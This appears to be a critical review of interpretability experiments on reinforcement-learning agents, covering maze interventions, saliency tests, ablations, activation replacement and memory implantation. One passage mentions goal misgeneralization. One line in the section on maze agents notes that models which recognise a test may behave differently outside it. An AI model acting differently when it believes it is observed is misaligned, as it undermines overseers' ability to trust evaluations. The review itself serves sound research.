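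In one of the six cases, an agent walks up a T-shaped maze and must choose the arm that contains a reward pill. The floor is either grass or sand, and in the standard mazes the floor type always indicates which side has the pill. One agent had trained only on the standard mazes, and another had trained on all four combinations of floor and side. Both almost always collected the pill in the standard mazes, so watching them there could not show whether they were following the pill or the floor.

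Let R be the side with the pill, F the floor and T the arm that the agent chooses. In the runs where the pill happens to be on the left, the agent goes left with probability

P(T = left | R = left) = Σ_f P(T = left | F = f, R = left) P(F = f | R = left).

In the standard mazes, P(F = f | R = left) is 1 for one floor and 0 for the other, so the sum covers only mazes in which the floor also points left. If the analyst puts the pill on the left regardless of the floor, the last factor changes:

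P(T = left | do(R = left)) = Σ_f P(T = left | F = f, R = left) P(F = f).

Now both floors count. An agent that follows only the floor goes left on one of them and right on the other, so if the floors are equally common the result is about one half. Déletang and colleagues estimated these probabilities from 1,000 runs:

| Situation | Trained on matching mazes | Trained on all combinations |
|---|---|---|
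| Pill happens to be on the left; agent goes left | 0.996 | 0.996 |
| Pill happens to be on the right; agent goes right | 0.987 | 0.996 |
| Analyst puts the pill on the left; agent goes left | 0.536 | 0.996 |
| Analyst puts the pill on the right; agent goes right | 0.473 | 0.996 |
| Analyst lays the "left" floor; agent goes left | 0.996 | 0.515 |
| Analyst lays the "right" floor; agent goes right | 0.987 | 0.497 |

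The agent that trained on matching mazes followed the floor and was almost indifferent to the pill, while the other agent did the opposite. (The paper's text and results table disagree about which floor goes with which side, but this doesn't affect the conclusion.) Moving the pill was enough to show that something was wrong with the floor-following agent. To find out what it followed instead, the analyst had to think of the floor as a possible cue, which was easy in a maze with so few features. Déletang and colleagues expect this step to be much harder in general. They report the number of runs but no confidence intervals.

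A similar experiment tested an agent that had trained only with rewards in the southern quarter of a room. The agent collected 99% of the rewards there, but 71% of those in the west, 51% in the east and 23% in the north.

In another case, two agents, red and blue, move left or right at the same time. One, the leader, chooses at random, and the other usually copies it. Observation can't show which is the leader, because the pattern of moves is the same either way. So the analyst forces red to go left. If red is the leader, blue should nearly always go left. If blue goes right, the probability that blue is the leader rises from 50% to 82%, and if blue goes left, it falls to 36%.

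### Testing claims from saliency maps

In these small mazes, the researchers knew which features to vary. For agents that play video games, researchers have often taken their hypotheses from saliency maps. Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019), in *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, examined how often such hypotheses were tested. In 90 papers, they found 46 claims that used saliency maps as evidence about an agent. Forty of the claims proposed explanations for the agent's behaviour, but only three came with any further experiment. Some were hard to test. For example, it is unclear what observation could refute the claim that an agent in the submarine game Seaquest had "misunderstood" a diver as an enemy. By contrast, researchers who suspected that an agent had memorized its routes in Ms. Pac-Man tested the idea by placing an extra pellet next to a familiar route. The agent repeated its usual moves and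 left the pellet uneaten.

Atrey and colleagues proposed a standard form for such claims: certain objects are salient, so the agent has learned a certain representation, which results in a certain behaviour. The experimenter then changes the game and predicts how the saliency map should change. Most saliency methods blur or mask pixels, which creates images that the game would never produce. Atrey and colleagues instead changed the state of the game, so that the game rendered the new image, using ToyBox, a reimplementation of Atari games with adjustable settings. They also tried to preserve the concept in the hypothesis. For example, a gap in a wall of bricks is still a gap after the wall is shifted sideways. A "fat-hand" intervention accidentally changes other relevant things. Teleporting the player, for example, changes its distance from every enemy.

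They tested three claims on agents they had trained. In Breakout, the player bounces a ball off a paddle to destroy a wall of bricks, and a well-known strategy is to dig a tunnel and send the ball through it. The map was bright around the tunnel, which suggested that the agent had learned to aim at tunnels. If so, the bright area should have moved with the tunnel when the researchers shifted the bricks. Instead, it faded when the bricks moved left and grew brighter when they moved right. Moving the ball and paddle as well did not restore the original pattern.

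The other two claims came from Amidar, a maze game similar to Pac-Man. The score on the screen was often as salient as the player's own character, so perhaps the agent used the score to keep track of its route. The researchers reset the displayed score at intervals, replaced it with random numbers, froze it, or made it count down from 3,000. Each change altered how much reward the agent collected, usually because the agent died early, so the displayed score influenced its behaviour. But the saliency of the score barely changed. For maps based on whole objects, the correlations between the change in reward and the change in saliency were weak, ranging from 0.04 to 0.27. Atrey and colleagues describe all but one of these correlations as statistically insignificant, although their appendix lists p-values below 0.001 for three of the four.

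The last claim was that enemies become more salient as they approach, because the agent is watching for collisions. Recordings of ordinary play seemed to confirm this. In saliency maps made by blurring parts of the image, saliency fell with distance for all five enemies, with correlations between −0.19 and −0.32. When the researchers moved the enemies directly, only one of the five correlations was statistically significant, at −0.13.

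Atrey and colleagues concluded that saliency maps are useful for exploratory analysis but cannot explain behaviour by themselves. Their experiments support this conclusion but don't refute all three claims about the agents. In the tunnel and enemy tests, they measured only how the maps changed. They did not count how often the agent hit the ball into a moved tunnel, so it may have aimed at tunnels even though the map was a poor guide to whether it did.

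Saliency maps are still among the main tools for explaining such agents, according to *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2025), and researchers have since used them to make a successful prediction. In *Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Beylier, Selder and colleagues (2025) added up the saliency of each object over 50 images instead of interpreting single images by eye. They compared ten agents from each of four training algorithms. In Breakout, about 60% of the saliency was on the bricks for DQN and QR-DQN, which learn to estimate the value of each action, compared with about 20% for A2C and PPO, which adjust the policy directly.

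If these numbers reflect what the agents rely on, changing the colour of the bricks should harm DQN and QR-DQN more. The researchers measured the relative change in reward,

Δr = (r_changed − r_original) / r_original,

which is −1 if the agent no longer scores at all. It approached −1 for DQN and QR-DQN and stayed near 0 for A2C and PPO. Recolouring the score display and the wall above the bricks, which covered a similar number of pixels, had no measurable effect on any of the agents. This control makes it unlikely that DQN and QR-DQN simply fail after any change of colour.

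Beylier and colleagues also built a version of Pong with a second ball that earned no reward. This ball still received some saliency, and agents sometimes played it. When they could reach only one of the two balls, they mostly chose the one with more saliency, even after the researchers swapped the balls' colours.

### Memory and planning in a foraging agent

Pong and Breakout have few objects, so a researcher can list the cues an agent might use. In a larger world, it may not even be obvious what the agent is doing. *Deep RL Needs Deep Behavior Analysis* introduces ForageWorld, a grid of 96 by 96 squares in which the agent sees only the 9 by 11 squares around it. The agent has to eat, drink, sleep and avoid predators. It eats cows, which live in scattered patches that run out as it eats and refill slowly. Its reward at each step depends on how many of four quantities (health, food, water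 and energy) are above half their maximum. Each episode uses a new arena, so the agent has to find the patches and then return to them.

The policy is a recurrent network. One layer, with 512 units, receives its own previous activations along with each new observation, so the network can carry information from step to step. The agent is also model-free, meaning it has no separate component that predicts how the world will respond to its actions. The researchers added one extra training objective, reporting the agent's current position relative to its starting point.

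The team used software from animal ecology to classify the agents' movement by step length and turning angle. The agents began each episode with widening loops around the starting point and later travelled more directly between patches they had already found. The loops resemble the search paths of ants and bees, although the team compared them only by eye.

To find out how agents chose between patches, the team fitted a logistic regression to 7,978 decisions by five agents. The regression estimates how each of several variables changes the odds of a choice. The agents tended to choose patches that they had visited recently and where they had seen many cows, and they slightly avoided patches where they had met predators. The variables explained only a modest part of the choices, with a pseudo-R² of 0.12, where 0 means no improvement over guessing. The effect of time spent in a patch is unclear,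 because a figure caption describes a mild preference for longer visits but the regression table has a small negative coefficient.

The two strongest effects were apparent preferences for patches the agent had left recently and for patches with many cows, but simpler habits could produce both. A recently left patch is usually close by, and the regression did not include distance, so an agent that always went to the nearest patch would also seem to prefer recent ones. The team counted a patch as chosen only if the agent ate there, so an agent that wandered at random would seem to prefer patches with many cows because it would eat there more often. Moving the patches or changing the number of cows would separate these explanations, but the team analysed only choices that the agents made without such interventions.

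**Evidence from activations.** The team also trained linear decoders to predict the agent's past or future position from its 512 current activations, fitting each decoder to the first three quarters of an episode and testing it on the rest. The decoders did better than chance up to 50 to 100 steps into the past and future. The team took this as evidence of long memory and of implicit planning, which is planning by a network with no part designed for it.

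The results about the future are weaker evidence of planning than they seem. The team had trained the network to report its current position, which already helps to predict later ones. For example, an agent near the edge of the arena can only stay there or move inwards. The chance baseline was the agent's average displacement. A stricter baseline would be a decoder that receives only the agent's position and direction of movement. If a decoder using the full set of activations predicted future positions no better than this baseline, there would be no reason to think the network represented a plan.

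The team changed the network or the training and then trained new agents, rather than altering agents that were already trained. Agents without a recurrent layer got stuck in small loops and died much sooner, which is good evidence that the task requires memory. Agents that could not hurt predators moved and survived about as well as the others, which suggests that the original agents mainly relied on avoiding predators.

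When the team trained new agents without the position objective, the decoders' accuracy fell to chance. These agents did worse in large arenas, but their patterns of movement hardly changed. So an agent can explore in loops and return to food without the position signal that the decoders had read. The original agents may still use that signal, since two networks can learn the same behaviour in different ways. Testing this would require changing the signal in a trained agent and seeing where the agent goes.

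The evidence for memory is therefore much stronger than the evidence for planning. The April 2026 account of *Deep RL Needs Deep Behavior Analysis* acknowledges that behaviour alone can hardly show whether an agent plans. An agent that walks towards food may have planned its route, or it may be deciding afresh at every step or following a simple rule.

### Failures that have several explanations

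If changing one feature of the world changes what an agent does, that feature influences its behaviour. Failure in a changed environment is harder to explain, because the change may just have made the task more difficult. Blüml, Tatai and colleagues (2025) addressed this problem in *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence* by making Atari games easier. In Freeway, where a chicken has to cross a busy road, they stopped all the cars. More than 120 people practised an original game for 10 to 15 minutes, then played both the original and the altered version. On the altered versions, people's scores rose in 13 of 15 games and fell in two. The scores of IMPALA, the most robust of the standard deep-learning agents, fell by more than half in ten of the 15.

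Blüml and colleagues conclude that the agents learned shortcuts. They have good evidence for this in Pong, where agents rely on the opponent's paddle even though saliency maps highlight the ball and both paddles. A lower score alone is weaker evidence, since an agent that has never seen a stationary car may fail just because the images are unfamiliar. A hypothesis about a shortcut is more convincing if it predicts a particular mistake. In the T-maze, the floor-following hypothesis predicted which arm the agent would choose on each floor, and the agent chose that arm at least 98% of the time.

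Success can also mislead researchers about how an agent works. Déletang and colleagues tested two agents in a maze where a tile at the entrance shows which side the reward is on. The agents can see only one square in each direction, so the tile is soon out of sight. One agent had a recurrent memory and the other had none, yet both chose the correct side at least 97% of the time. The agent without memory stored the information in its position by following the wall on the correct side to the end.

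The researchers revealed this by pushing each agent to the opposite wall partway through the run. The agent with memory still reached the correct side in more than 99% of runs. The agent without memory did so in 11% of runs when the reward was on the left and in less than 1% when it was on the right. Without the push, the agents' success rates did not distinguish them. A further difficulty is that agents that can recognize a test, as some language models can, may behave differently outside it.

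### Different mechanisms with identical behaviour

Some differences between networks would not show up in any environment. Suppose the maze has four possible tiles at the entrance. Grass and moss mean the reward is on the left, while sand and gravel mean it is on the right. One network stores the type of tile and computes the side at the end of the corridor. Another computes the side immediately and stores only "left" or "right". The two agents turn the same way as each other in every run, even if an experimenter pushes them to the other wall, makes the corridor longer or moves the reward.

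More tests of this kind would not help. For a given random seed, a policy's action depends only on the observations it has received so far, so we can write

aₜ = f(o₁, o₂, …, oₜ).

Changing the environment changes the observations but not f. Two networks that compute the same f respond in the same way to every possible environment, even if they compute it by different steps. In practice, two networks can even compute quite different functions without anyone noticing, because an experimenter can try only a small fraction of the possible observation sequences.

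To tell the two maze networks apart, the experimenter has to examine their activations. Halfway down the corridor, the network that remembers the tile would have different activations after grass than after moss, while the network that remembers only the side would have the same activations after both.

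## Experiments that switch off parts of the network

The simplest experiment on the inside of a network is to switch off some of its units. Meyes and colleagues did this to agents trained on three control tasks. In pendulum swing-up, the agent swings a hanging pendulum upright and holds it there. In cart-pole balancing, it keeps a pole upright on a cart by moving the cart along a rail. Cart-pole swing-up combines the two, with a pole that starts hanging and that the agent can raise only by moving the cart.

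They trained one agent per task for 800,000 time steps. The training algorithm uses two networks, an actor that chooses actions and a critic that estimates how good those actions are. They ablated only the actor, which is the policy. The intact agents had returns of 886.4 for cart-pole swing-up, −275.87 for pendulum swing-up and 1,000 for balancing. To compare tasks, they rescaled the returns so that 0 was the minimum in each environment and 1 was the intact agent's return.

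### Sliding windows

In each ablation, they set a block of neighbouring units in one layer to zero for a whole episode. They used 13 block sizes, from 5% to 90% of the layer, and moved the block along the layer ten units at a time. For a layer of N units and a block of w units, the number of possible positions is

⌊(N − w)/10⌋ + 1,

where ⌊ ⌋ means rounding down. The paper gives 29 positions in four cases, but the formula gives 29 in only two of them.

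| Layer | Block | Positions by the formula | Positions reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| First (400 units) | 5%, or 20 units | 39 | 29 |
| First (400 units) | 30%, or 120 units | 29 | 29 |
| Second (300 units) | 5%, or 15 units | 29 | 29 |
| Second (300 units) | 30%, or 90 units | 22 | 29 |

This may be a slip in the text, but it leaves readers unsure whether the plot of 5% blocks in the first layer is missing ten results.

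The overlap between blocks matters more. Each block of 120 units starts ten units after the previous one and shares 110 units with it, so the 29 results are far from independent. Only three such blocks fit into the layer without overlapping. The blocks are also arbitrary groups, because the units in a fully connected layer can be renumbered without changing the network's output. Randomly drawn groups would have served the same purpose with less overlap.

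Researchers can also choose units based on a hypothesis about behaviour. *Neural dynamics of robust legged robots* started from the action of a robot's right hind hip as the robot recovered from a disturbance. It then used gradients, which measure how sensitive an output is to each input, to estimate which upstream neurons drove the hip.

### Different layers in different networks

When Meyes and colleagues zeroed 30% of the first layer, returns usually fell in both swing-up tasks, although zeroing some blocks made no difference and zeroing a few raised the return. The balancing agent was unaffected, and it generally still performed well with half of that layer zeroed. Zeroing 30% of the second layer sharply lowered returns in both cart tasks, with two exceptions, while the pendulum agent's return fell only slightly even with a third of the layer zeroed.

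They concluded that the first layer represents how to swing up and the second how to control the cart. But they based this conclusion on a comparison of three separately trained networks. The first layers of the pendulum and balancing agents have the same size and position, but they may not have the same function.

The tasks also differ in difficulty. An agent that keeps a pole nearly upright needs only small corrections, roughly proportional to the pole's lean and speed, and a few first-layer units may be enough to compute them. This would explain the balancing agent's robustness without assuming that any layer is specialised for swinging up. There was also only one agent per task, so another training run might have produced a different pattern.

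### Double dissociation

Neuroscientists who want to show that two functions are separate look for a double dissociation, in which damage to one area impairs task X but spares task Y, and damage to another area impairs Y but spares X. *Functional localization and double dissociations* (Medler, Dawson and Kingstone, 2005) gives the classic example of Paul Broca's patients, who could understand language but not speak, and Carl Wernicke's, who could speak but understood little.

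Finding only that damage impairs X and spares Y would be much weaker evidence, because X may simply be harder, so that any damage affects it sooner. Difficulty alone cannot explain why other damage impairs Y and spares X.

To test the claim about layers this way, a researcher would train one network on both pendulum swing-up and cart-pole balancing. The claim predicts the following results.

| Ablation in the same network | Pendulum swing-up | Cart-pole balancing |
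|---|---|---|
| Part of the first layer | Fails | Succeeds |
| A similar part of the second layer | Succeeds | Fails |

The existing cart-pole swing-up agent is unsuitable because it raises the pole by moving the cart, so damage to cart control would also spoil the swing-up. Every signal passes through both layers in turn, so completely switching off either layer stops all behaviour. Groups of units within a layer are therefore better candidates for separate functions than whole layers.

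*A neural circuit framework for economic choice* has a design closer to what is needed. It trained 20 networks on several decision tasks each and identified the neurons whose activity fell as the value of an offer or a choice rose. It then set those neurons' activity to zero and measured how much performance dropped on all five tasks.

Even a double dissociation can make a network look more neatly divided than it is. Medler and colleagues trained a small network to solve four types of logic problem and set each of its nine middle units to zero in turn. Without unit 5, the network made 96 errors on each of the two types of "If … then" problem and none on the others. Without unit 6, it made 192 errors, all on "Not both … and" problems. But the activations showed that unit 5 responded to "Not both … and" problems as well as "If … then" problems, so its role was broader than the errors suggested.

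In much larger networks, the result depends on the size of the parts. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, studied six tasks in five language models. For each task they found a circuit, here a set of parts that seemed important to the model's answers, and ablated it. They then measured

specificity gap = (accuracy lost on a task after ablating its own circuit) − (average accuracy lost on that task after ablating the other tasks' circuits).

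When the parts were attention heads and MLP blocks, the large building blocks of a language model, the gap was only 0.7 or 5.4 percentage points, depending on how the circuits were found. Removing another task's circuit hurt a task almost as much as removing its own. For circuits of single neurons, the gap was 29.4 or 26.8 points. A large part, such as a layer of a policy, can therefore be necessary for a task only because it is necessary for nearly everything. The neuron circuits were more specific but less stable across examples. Typically, only about 4% of the neurons in one example's circuit appeared in the circuits for at least half of the task's examples.

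### Units that follow the action

Meyes and colleagues also calculated the correlation between each unit's activation and the actor's output during an episode, then took the mean and variance of these correlations across the layer. A high variance means that some units correlate with the output much more strongly than others, or in the opposite direction.

In the cart-pole swing-up agent, they highlighted two 5% blocks in the first layer, units 100 to 119 and units 270 to 289. Ablating either block made the agent fail. Ablating the first produced a high mean and variance, as they had predicted for a low return. Ablating the second produced low values, which led them to extend the hypothesis. The paper is inconsistent about the second block, since an earlier passage describes a general increase in correlation after both ablations.

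They then looked at every block size in all three tasks.

| Task | Correlations in the ablated agents with the highest returns |
|---|---|
| Cart-pole swing-up | Low variance |
| Pendulum swing-up | High mean and high variance |
| Cart-pole balancing | Low mean and low variance |

The pendulum result is the opposite of the original prediction. The hypothesis was then revised so that controlling a cart requires units with general roles, while swinging up a pendulum requires specialised ones. This version is lower on the ladder of hypotheses that Leavitt and Morcos describe, because it was written to fit all three results.

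It may still be true. To test it, a researcher could write down the predicted direction for each task, train new agents from different seeds and repeat the ablations. Random guesses would get all three directions right one time in eight, so each task needs several agents.

The altered correlations may also be a result of the agent's failure rather than its cause, because they come from episodes in which the damaged agent was already failing. When the pole spins out of control, the network receives unusual observations, which change its activations. A researcher could avoid this problem by recording the states from one of the intact agent's episodes and feeding the same states to the ablated network. Any change in the correlations would then come from the ablation alone.

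A correlation between a unit's activity and the action does not measure how much the unit contributes to that action. *Downstream network transformations dissociate neural activity from causal functional contributions* compared units' activity with their contributions in a network trained to predict a chaotic sequence. The activity of the unit with the largest output weight hardly fluctuated, but its contribution varied strongly. The unit with the smallest output weight showed the opposite pattern.

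### Maps of a layer's activity

Averages over an episode cannot show when an agent goes wrong, so Meyes and colleagues recorded the activity of a whole layer at each of an episode's 1,000 steps. Each step gave a point in 400 or 300 dimensions, depending on the layer. They plotted these points in two dimensions using UMAP, a method that places similar points close together.

For the intact cart-pole swing-up agent, the points followed a path that matched the stages of the task. They moved along one curve while the cart swung the pole up, then jumped to another when the cart reached the end of the rail and changed direction. During balancing, they alternated between two curves, one for each direction of the cart. The curves merged when the cart and pole were almost still and separated again when the pole began to tip.

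The maps of damaged agents looked different. After one ablation in the first layer, the points strayed slightly from the normal path during the swing-up and left it completely soon after. This agent kept dropping the pole and starting again. After an ablation in the second layer, the agent balanced the pole briefly and then let it spin until the end of the episode, while the points moved in a ring.

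They concluded that the network needs to alternate between two activation states to balance the pole. The maps can't show this, because an agent that never balances the pole never reaches the states that come with balancing, so the two curves would be missing whatever caused it to fail. A better test would leave all the units on and remove only the difference between the two curves from the layer's activations. If the alternation is necessary, the agent should swing the pole up normally and then fail to balance it.

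They were also surprised that very similar states could produce very different activations. They suggested that the same state might evoke different activity depending on when it occurs. But their actor has no memory. Its activations at step t are

hₜ = g(sₜ),

where sₜ is the current state and the function g is fixed after training. If two states are identical, their activations are identical, whether they occur at step 10 or step 900.

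Velocity is a more likely explanation. A pole that leans one degree to the left may be falling further or swinging back. Both look the same in a still image, but their velocities have opposite signs and they may need opposite pushes. A researcher could check whether velocity separates the two curves. Feeding the recorded states to the network in shuffled order would confirm that timing has no effect.

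### Backup units and competing units

Many of the ablations had little effect on the return. Meyes and colleagues suggested that either the ablated units contributed nothing or other units carried the same information. Unlike ablating one group at a time, ablating groups together can distinguish these explanations.

An invented policy has two units, A and B. Both have an activation of 1 when the pole leans left and 0 otherwise, and the cart moves left if A + B is more than 0.5.

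| Units set to zero | A + B when the pole leans left | Result |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2 | The cart moves left and the pole stays up |
| A | 1 | The cart moves left and the pole stays up |
| B | 1 | The cart moves left and the pole stays up |
| A and B | 0 | The cart does not move left and the pole falls |

Ablating either unit alone does not change the success rate, but ablating both lowers it by 100 percentage points. The joint ablation would have had no effect if the units were idle, so the policy does use them.

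One way to divide the credit is the Shapley value, from game theory. It averages the effect of removing a unit over all possible orders of removal. Removing A first doesn't change the score, but removing it after B lowers the score by 100 points, so A's Shapley value is 50. B's is also 50.

Ablating a larger block is also a joint ablation, but only of neighbouring units. The order of units is arbitrary, so a unit's backup could be anywhere in the layer. The balancing agent may have coped with losing half of its first layer because many units were idle, or because the other half could do the same work. The 39 blocks of 20 units form 741 pairs, few enough to ablate every pair in simulation.

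Fakhar and Hilgetag (2022), in *Systematic perturbation of an artificial neural network*, compared single and joint ablations in a small network that played Space Invaders. The network averaged 337 points, against 148 for random play and 1,652 for people. Fakhar and Hilgetag removed every neuron and every connection one at a time, then estimated Shapley values from 1,000 random orders of removal.

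In the single ablations, removing neuron 0 with all 11 of its connections hardly changed the score. Puzzlingly, removing just one of those connections, a loop from neuron 0 back to itself, lowered the score more than any other single cut.

Neuron 0 was the output for "no action", and one of the inputs tended to excite it. The loop inhibited neuron 0 so that the network could select other actions. Removing only the loop made neuron 0 overactive, and the agent stopped moving. The agent kept playing after removal of the whole neuron, or of both the loop and the exciting input. Neuroscientists call this kind of recovery after a second lesion the Sprague effect.

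The Shapley values ranked neuron 0 as the most important, although removing it alone had little effect. To find the mechanism, Fakhar and Hilgetag had to examine the activity and connections of the parts that the values highlighted. Similar competition within the network might explain why switching off some parts raised the return in the control tasks. Meyes and colleagues also suggested that some units compete, but did not trace a particular case.

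### What to put in place of an activation

A low return after an ablation may also come from the zeros themselves. The units in the control agents output zero whenever their summed input is negative, so zero is an ordinary value for a unit that is often off. But some units may always be on in normal play, and 120 units may never all be off at once. The network also rescales each layer's values using their mean and spread, so zeroing part of the first layer changes the strength of the signals the second layer receives from the rest.

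Another invented example shows how much the replacement can matter. A unit's activation h is 4 when the pole leans left and 6 when it leans right, and both happen equally often. The next layer pushes the cart with a force of h − 5, where negative numbers mean left.

| Replacement | Value of h | Push on the cart |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4 or 6, according to the lean | Strength 1, in the correct direction |
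| Zero | 0 | Strength 5, always to the left |
| Mean | 5 | None |
| Resampling | 4 or 6 at random | Strength 1, in the wrong direction half the time |

All three replacements remove the information about which way the pole leans. Replacing the unit's output with zero also adds a push five times as strong as any that the intact agent makes. If the cart then runs into the end of the rail, we can learn little from the failure about what the unit normally contributes.

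Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, call the loss of information deletion and the addition of misleading information spoofing. To reduce spoofing, they replace an activation with the constant that does the least harm:

a* = argminₐ E[L(M(x; h = a), M(x))].

Here M(x) is the network's normal output for input x, M(x; h = a) is its output with h set to a, and L measures the difference between them. Setting h to any constant deletes the same information about x. So if another constant changes the output more than a* does, the extra change comes from spoofing.

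They tested this on GPT-2 small, an early language model, with sentences that the model completes with one of two names. For the median component, replacing its output with the least harmful constant did 11.1% as much harm as replacing it with zero, 33.0% as much as using the mean, and 17.7% as much as resampling. Most of the harm from the usual methods was therefore spoofing. Resampling uses natural values but still did more harm than the mean, probably because a natural value from another input can favor the wrong answer, like the wrong pushes in the table.

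*The Hydra Effect* (2023) calls resampling probably the most principled method, because every replacement value occurs naturally and the experimenter can choose which inputs to draw from. It also explains that resampling averages the effects of many replacements, whereas using the mean measures the effect of one average replacement. In the invented example, resampling gives random pushes and using the mean gives none.

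Both methods also leave some information in place. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) points out that they delete only what varies across the chosen inputs. If a researcher draws replacements only from balancing episodes, the activations will still carry whatever all balancing episodes have in common. Including the swing-up in the draws would remove more, but would also put swing-up activations into the network while it is balancing.

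Natural values can also form an unnatural combination. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) prove this geometrically in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*. Suppose that the activations of two units always stay within a circle of radius r, and that one input gives the point (r, 0) and another gives (0, r). If the experimenter combines the first unit's value from the first input with the second unit's value from the second input, the result is (r, r). This point lies outside the circle, at a distance of √2 r (about 1.41r) from the centre.

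Grant and colleagues found that three common methods for language models shift activations away from their natural values. Some shifts are harmless because later layers ignore them. Others can activate pathways that the network does not normally use, and may produce the predicted behaviour for the wrong reason. A shift is therefore a reason to check a result, but doesn't by itself invalidate it.

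The simplest check is to repeat an ablation with a different replacement value. Li and Subramani set activations to zero in their main experiments, then repeated them with the mean activation and reached the same conclusions. Nobody has run this check on the control agents, so the ablated units may contribute less than the agents' low returns suggest.

### Implanting a memory in a recurrent policy

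Li, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested necessity and sufficiency together by giving an agent a memory it had not acquired itself. In *Unraveling the Hidden Dynamical Structure in Recurrent Neural Policies*, they trained a recurrent network to navigate mazes on a 10-by-10 grid. Obstacles filled about 30% of the squares, and the agent saw only the 3-by-3 area around it. Each time it reached the goal, it returned to the start of the same maze but kept the activations that served as its memory. The agent had to explore at first and could then use what it had learned to take a shorter route.

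Once the agent had settled on a route, its memory went through the same sequence of activations on every run. These loops had the main property of a limit cycle, a repeating path to which a system returns after a small disturbance. When two simulations differed by a tiny amount, the distance between them shrank on average in trained networks but grew in networks with random weights. Such loops appeared in mazes and video games, with several types of recurrent network and two training methods. In the games Bossfight and Bigfish, where moving enemies or fish constantly change the scene, the memory took much longer to settle after a disturbance.

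They next compared the loops with the routes. They drew each route as a map whose values were highest on the route and fell with distance from it, and represented each loop by its centre. Canonical correlation analysis then looked for matching directions in the two sets of data. For a loop centre x and a route map y, it chooses lists of weights u and v to maximize

correlation(u · x, v · y),

then finds further pairs of directions in the same way. The first ten pairs all had correlations above 0.7. For comparison, they generated random activations that produced the same actions, and there the correlations collapsed after the first three pairs. So the match is not simply a result of producing the right actions.

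These correlations did not show that the agent used the matching directions. To test whether it did, the researchers took a stored memory from an agent that had already settled on its route and placed it in an agent at the start of an episode. In some runs they first replaced part of the memory with random noise, keeping either the top dimensions, which matched the routes most closely, or all the others. They recorded how many steps the receiving agent took to settle on the best route.

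| Memory at the start | Most common settling time |
|---|---|
| Empty | About 250 steps |
| Complete stored memory | About 50 steps |
| Top dimensions stored, the rest random | About 50 steps |
| Top dimensions random, the rest stored | About 250 steps |

Keeping only the top dimensions preserved the whole advantage, so they were sufficient for it when combined with the rest of the trained network. Randomizing them removed the advantage, so they were also necessary. The two edits had opposite predicted results, and both predictions were correct. This is much stronger evidence than a fall in return after an ablation, because many kinds of damage could make an agent fail, but few could make it skip about 200 steps of exploration.

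The result of randomizing the top dimensions is also hard to explain as general damage to the network. A badly disrupted agent should do worse than one with an empty memory, but this agent did about as well, as if it no longer remembered the route but could still explore.

The size of the noise remains a concern. In earlier tests, Li and colleagues added random noise to the whole memory, and in most environments the memory returned to the same loop. The top dimensions may hold the route, or the noise added to them may simply have been large enough to push the memory out of its loop. Adding equally strong noise to the same number of randomly chosen dimensions would distinguish between these explanations.

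They tested implanted memories in only one combination of task, network type and training method. They also don't say how many dimensions counted as "top". If that was nearly all of them, it is unsurprising that they were sufficient. The settling times are peaks read from histograms, reported without success rates or confidence intervals.

Implanting a memory from a different maze would be a stricter test of what the top dimensions contain. If they hold a particular route, the agent should start along that route even where it leads away from the goal. If they only put the network into a general "finished exploring" state, the agent should show no preference for the old route.

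## Predictions and edited activations in a maze-solving network

An earlier study, *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (Mini, Grietzer and colleagues, 2023), also used copying activations from one maze into another as a central test. The researchers found channels that seemed to hold the location of a piece of cheese, predicted what would happen if they overwrote those channels, and checked whether they were right. They also invited the public to predict the results before releasing them.

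*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* trained 15 networks to steer a mouse through randomly generated mazes to a piece of cheese. In training, the cheese for network n always lay within the n-by-n squares at the top right, and reaching it earned 10 points and ended the episode. Mini and colleagues mostly studied the network with n = 5, which has 15 convolutional layers, 3.5 million weights and no memory. At every step it receives an image of the whole maze and gives a probability for moving in each of the four directions and for staying put.

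In training, this agent reliably reached the cheese. When the cheese is somewhere it never was during training, the agent sometimes fetches it, sometimes heads for the top-right corner, and occasionally ends up in neither place. It still finds its way through the corridors. This is goal misgeneralization, in which an agent keeps its abilities in a new situation but uses them to pursue the wrong goal.

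The mazes have no loops, so there is only one shortest route between any two squares. The mouse starts at the bottom left. Its routes to the cheese and to the corner are usually the same at first, then split at a fork, which the team called the decision square. Some mazes have no such fork because the cheese lies on the way to the corner.

### Predictions before publication

Alex Turner, who supervised the project, published a questionnaire titled *Predictions for shard theory mechanistic interpretability results* (2023) under the username TurnTrout, after the team had finished its first experiments but before it released any results. Shard theory is the hypothesis that reinforcement learning gives an agent several separate influences on its decisions, called shards, each of which becomes active in situations like those where it earned reward. Turner wanted people to notice what surprised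 them, since results tend to look obvious afterwards, and promised to publish the findings whether or not they were impressive.

Some questions were open-ended, such as how the agent would behave with the cheese in an unfamiliar place, and others called for a probability. Three to six readers posted probabilities for each question below.

| Prediction | Readers' probabilities | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
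| An edit can at least halve how often the agent gets the cheese, while largely sparing its trips to the corner | 85–92% | Edits made moves towards the cheese much less likely, but the team did not report the rates in the question |
| A linear probe halfway through the network can recover the cheese's position with over 70% accuracy | 60–80% | The paper gives no probe result |
| The team will conclude that the policy combines a cheese-seeking part with a corner-seeking part | 60–85% | Broadly yes, though the team found the agent's goals "richer" than these two |
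| In at least 75% of mazes, changing 0.01% of activations or fewer can send the agent to a range of places | 1–40% | Such edits often worked, but the team did not report the share of mazes |
| The network has a single objective towards which it plans | 0.5–80% | The team concluded that it has several goals |

The layer that the team edited has 32,768 activations, so 0.01% is about three of them. Readers disagreed most about the single objective, partly because of the wording. One reader gave a probability of 99% if merely detecting the cheese counts, and 15% if it doesn't, to the claim that the network stores some influence on its decisions in an obvious form. The same reader wrote "conclude what you want" instead of answering the question about the team's conclusion.

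Turner promised a later post with the team's own answers. Turner, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) repeated the promise in *Understanding and controlling a maze-solving policy network*, the post that gave the first results. The post with the answers does not seem to have appeared. The team's series, *Interpreting a Maze-Solving Network* (2023), consists of the questionnaire, two posts of experiments and a statistical follow-up. Turner also told a reader that the team had no answers to some of the questions and had included those partly to hide what it had found.

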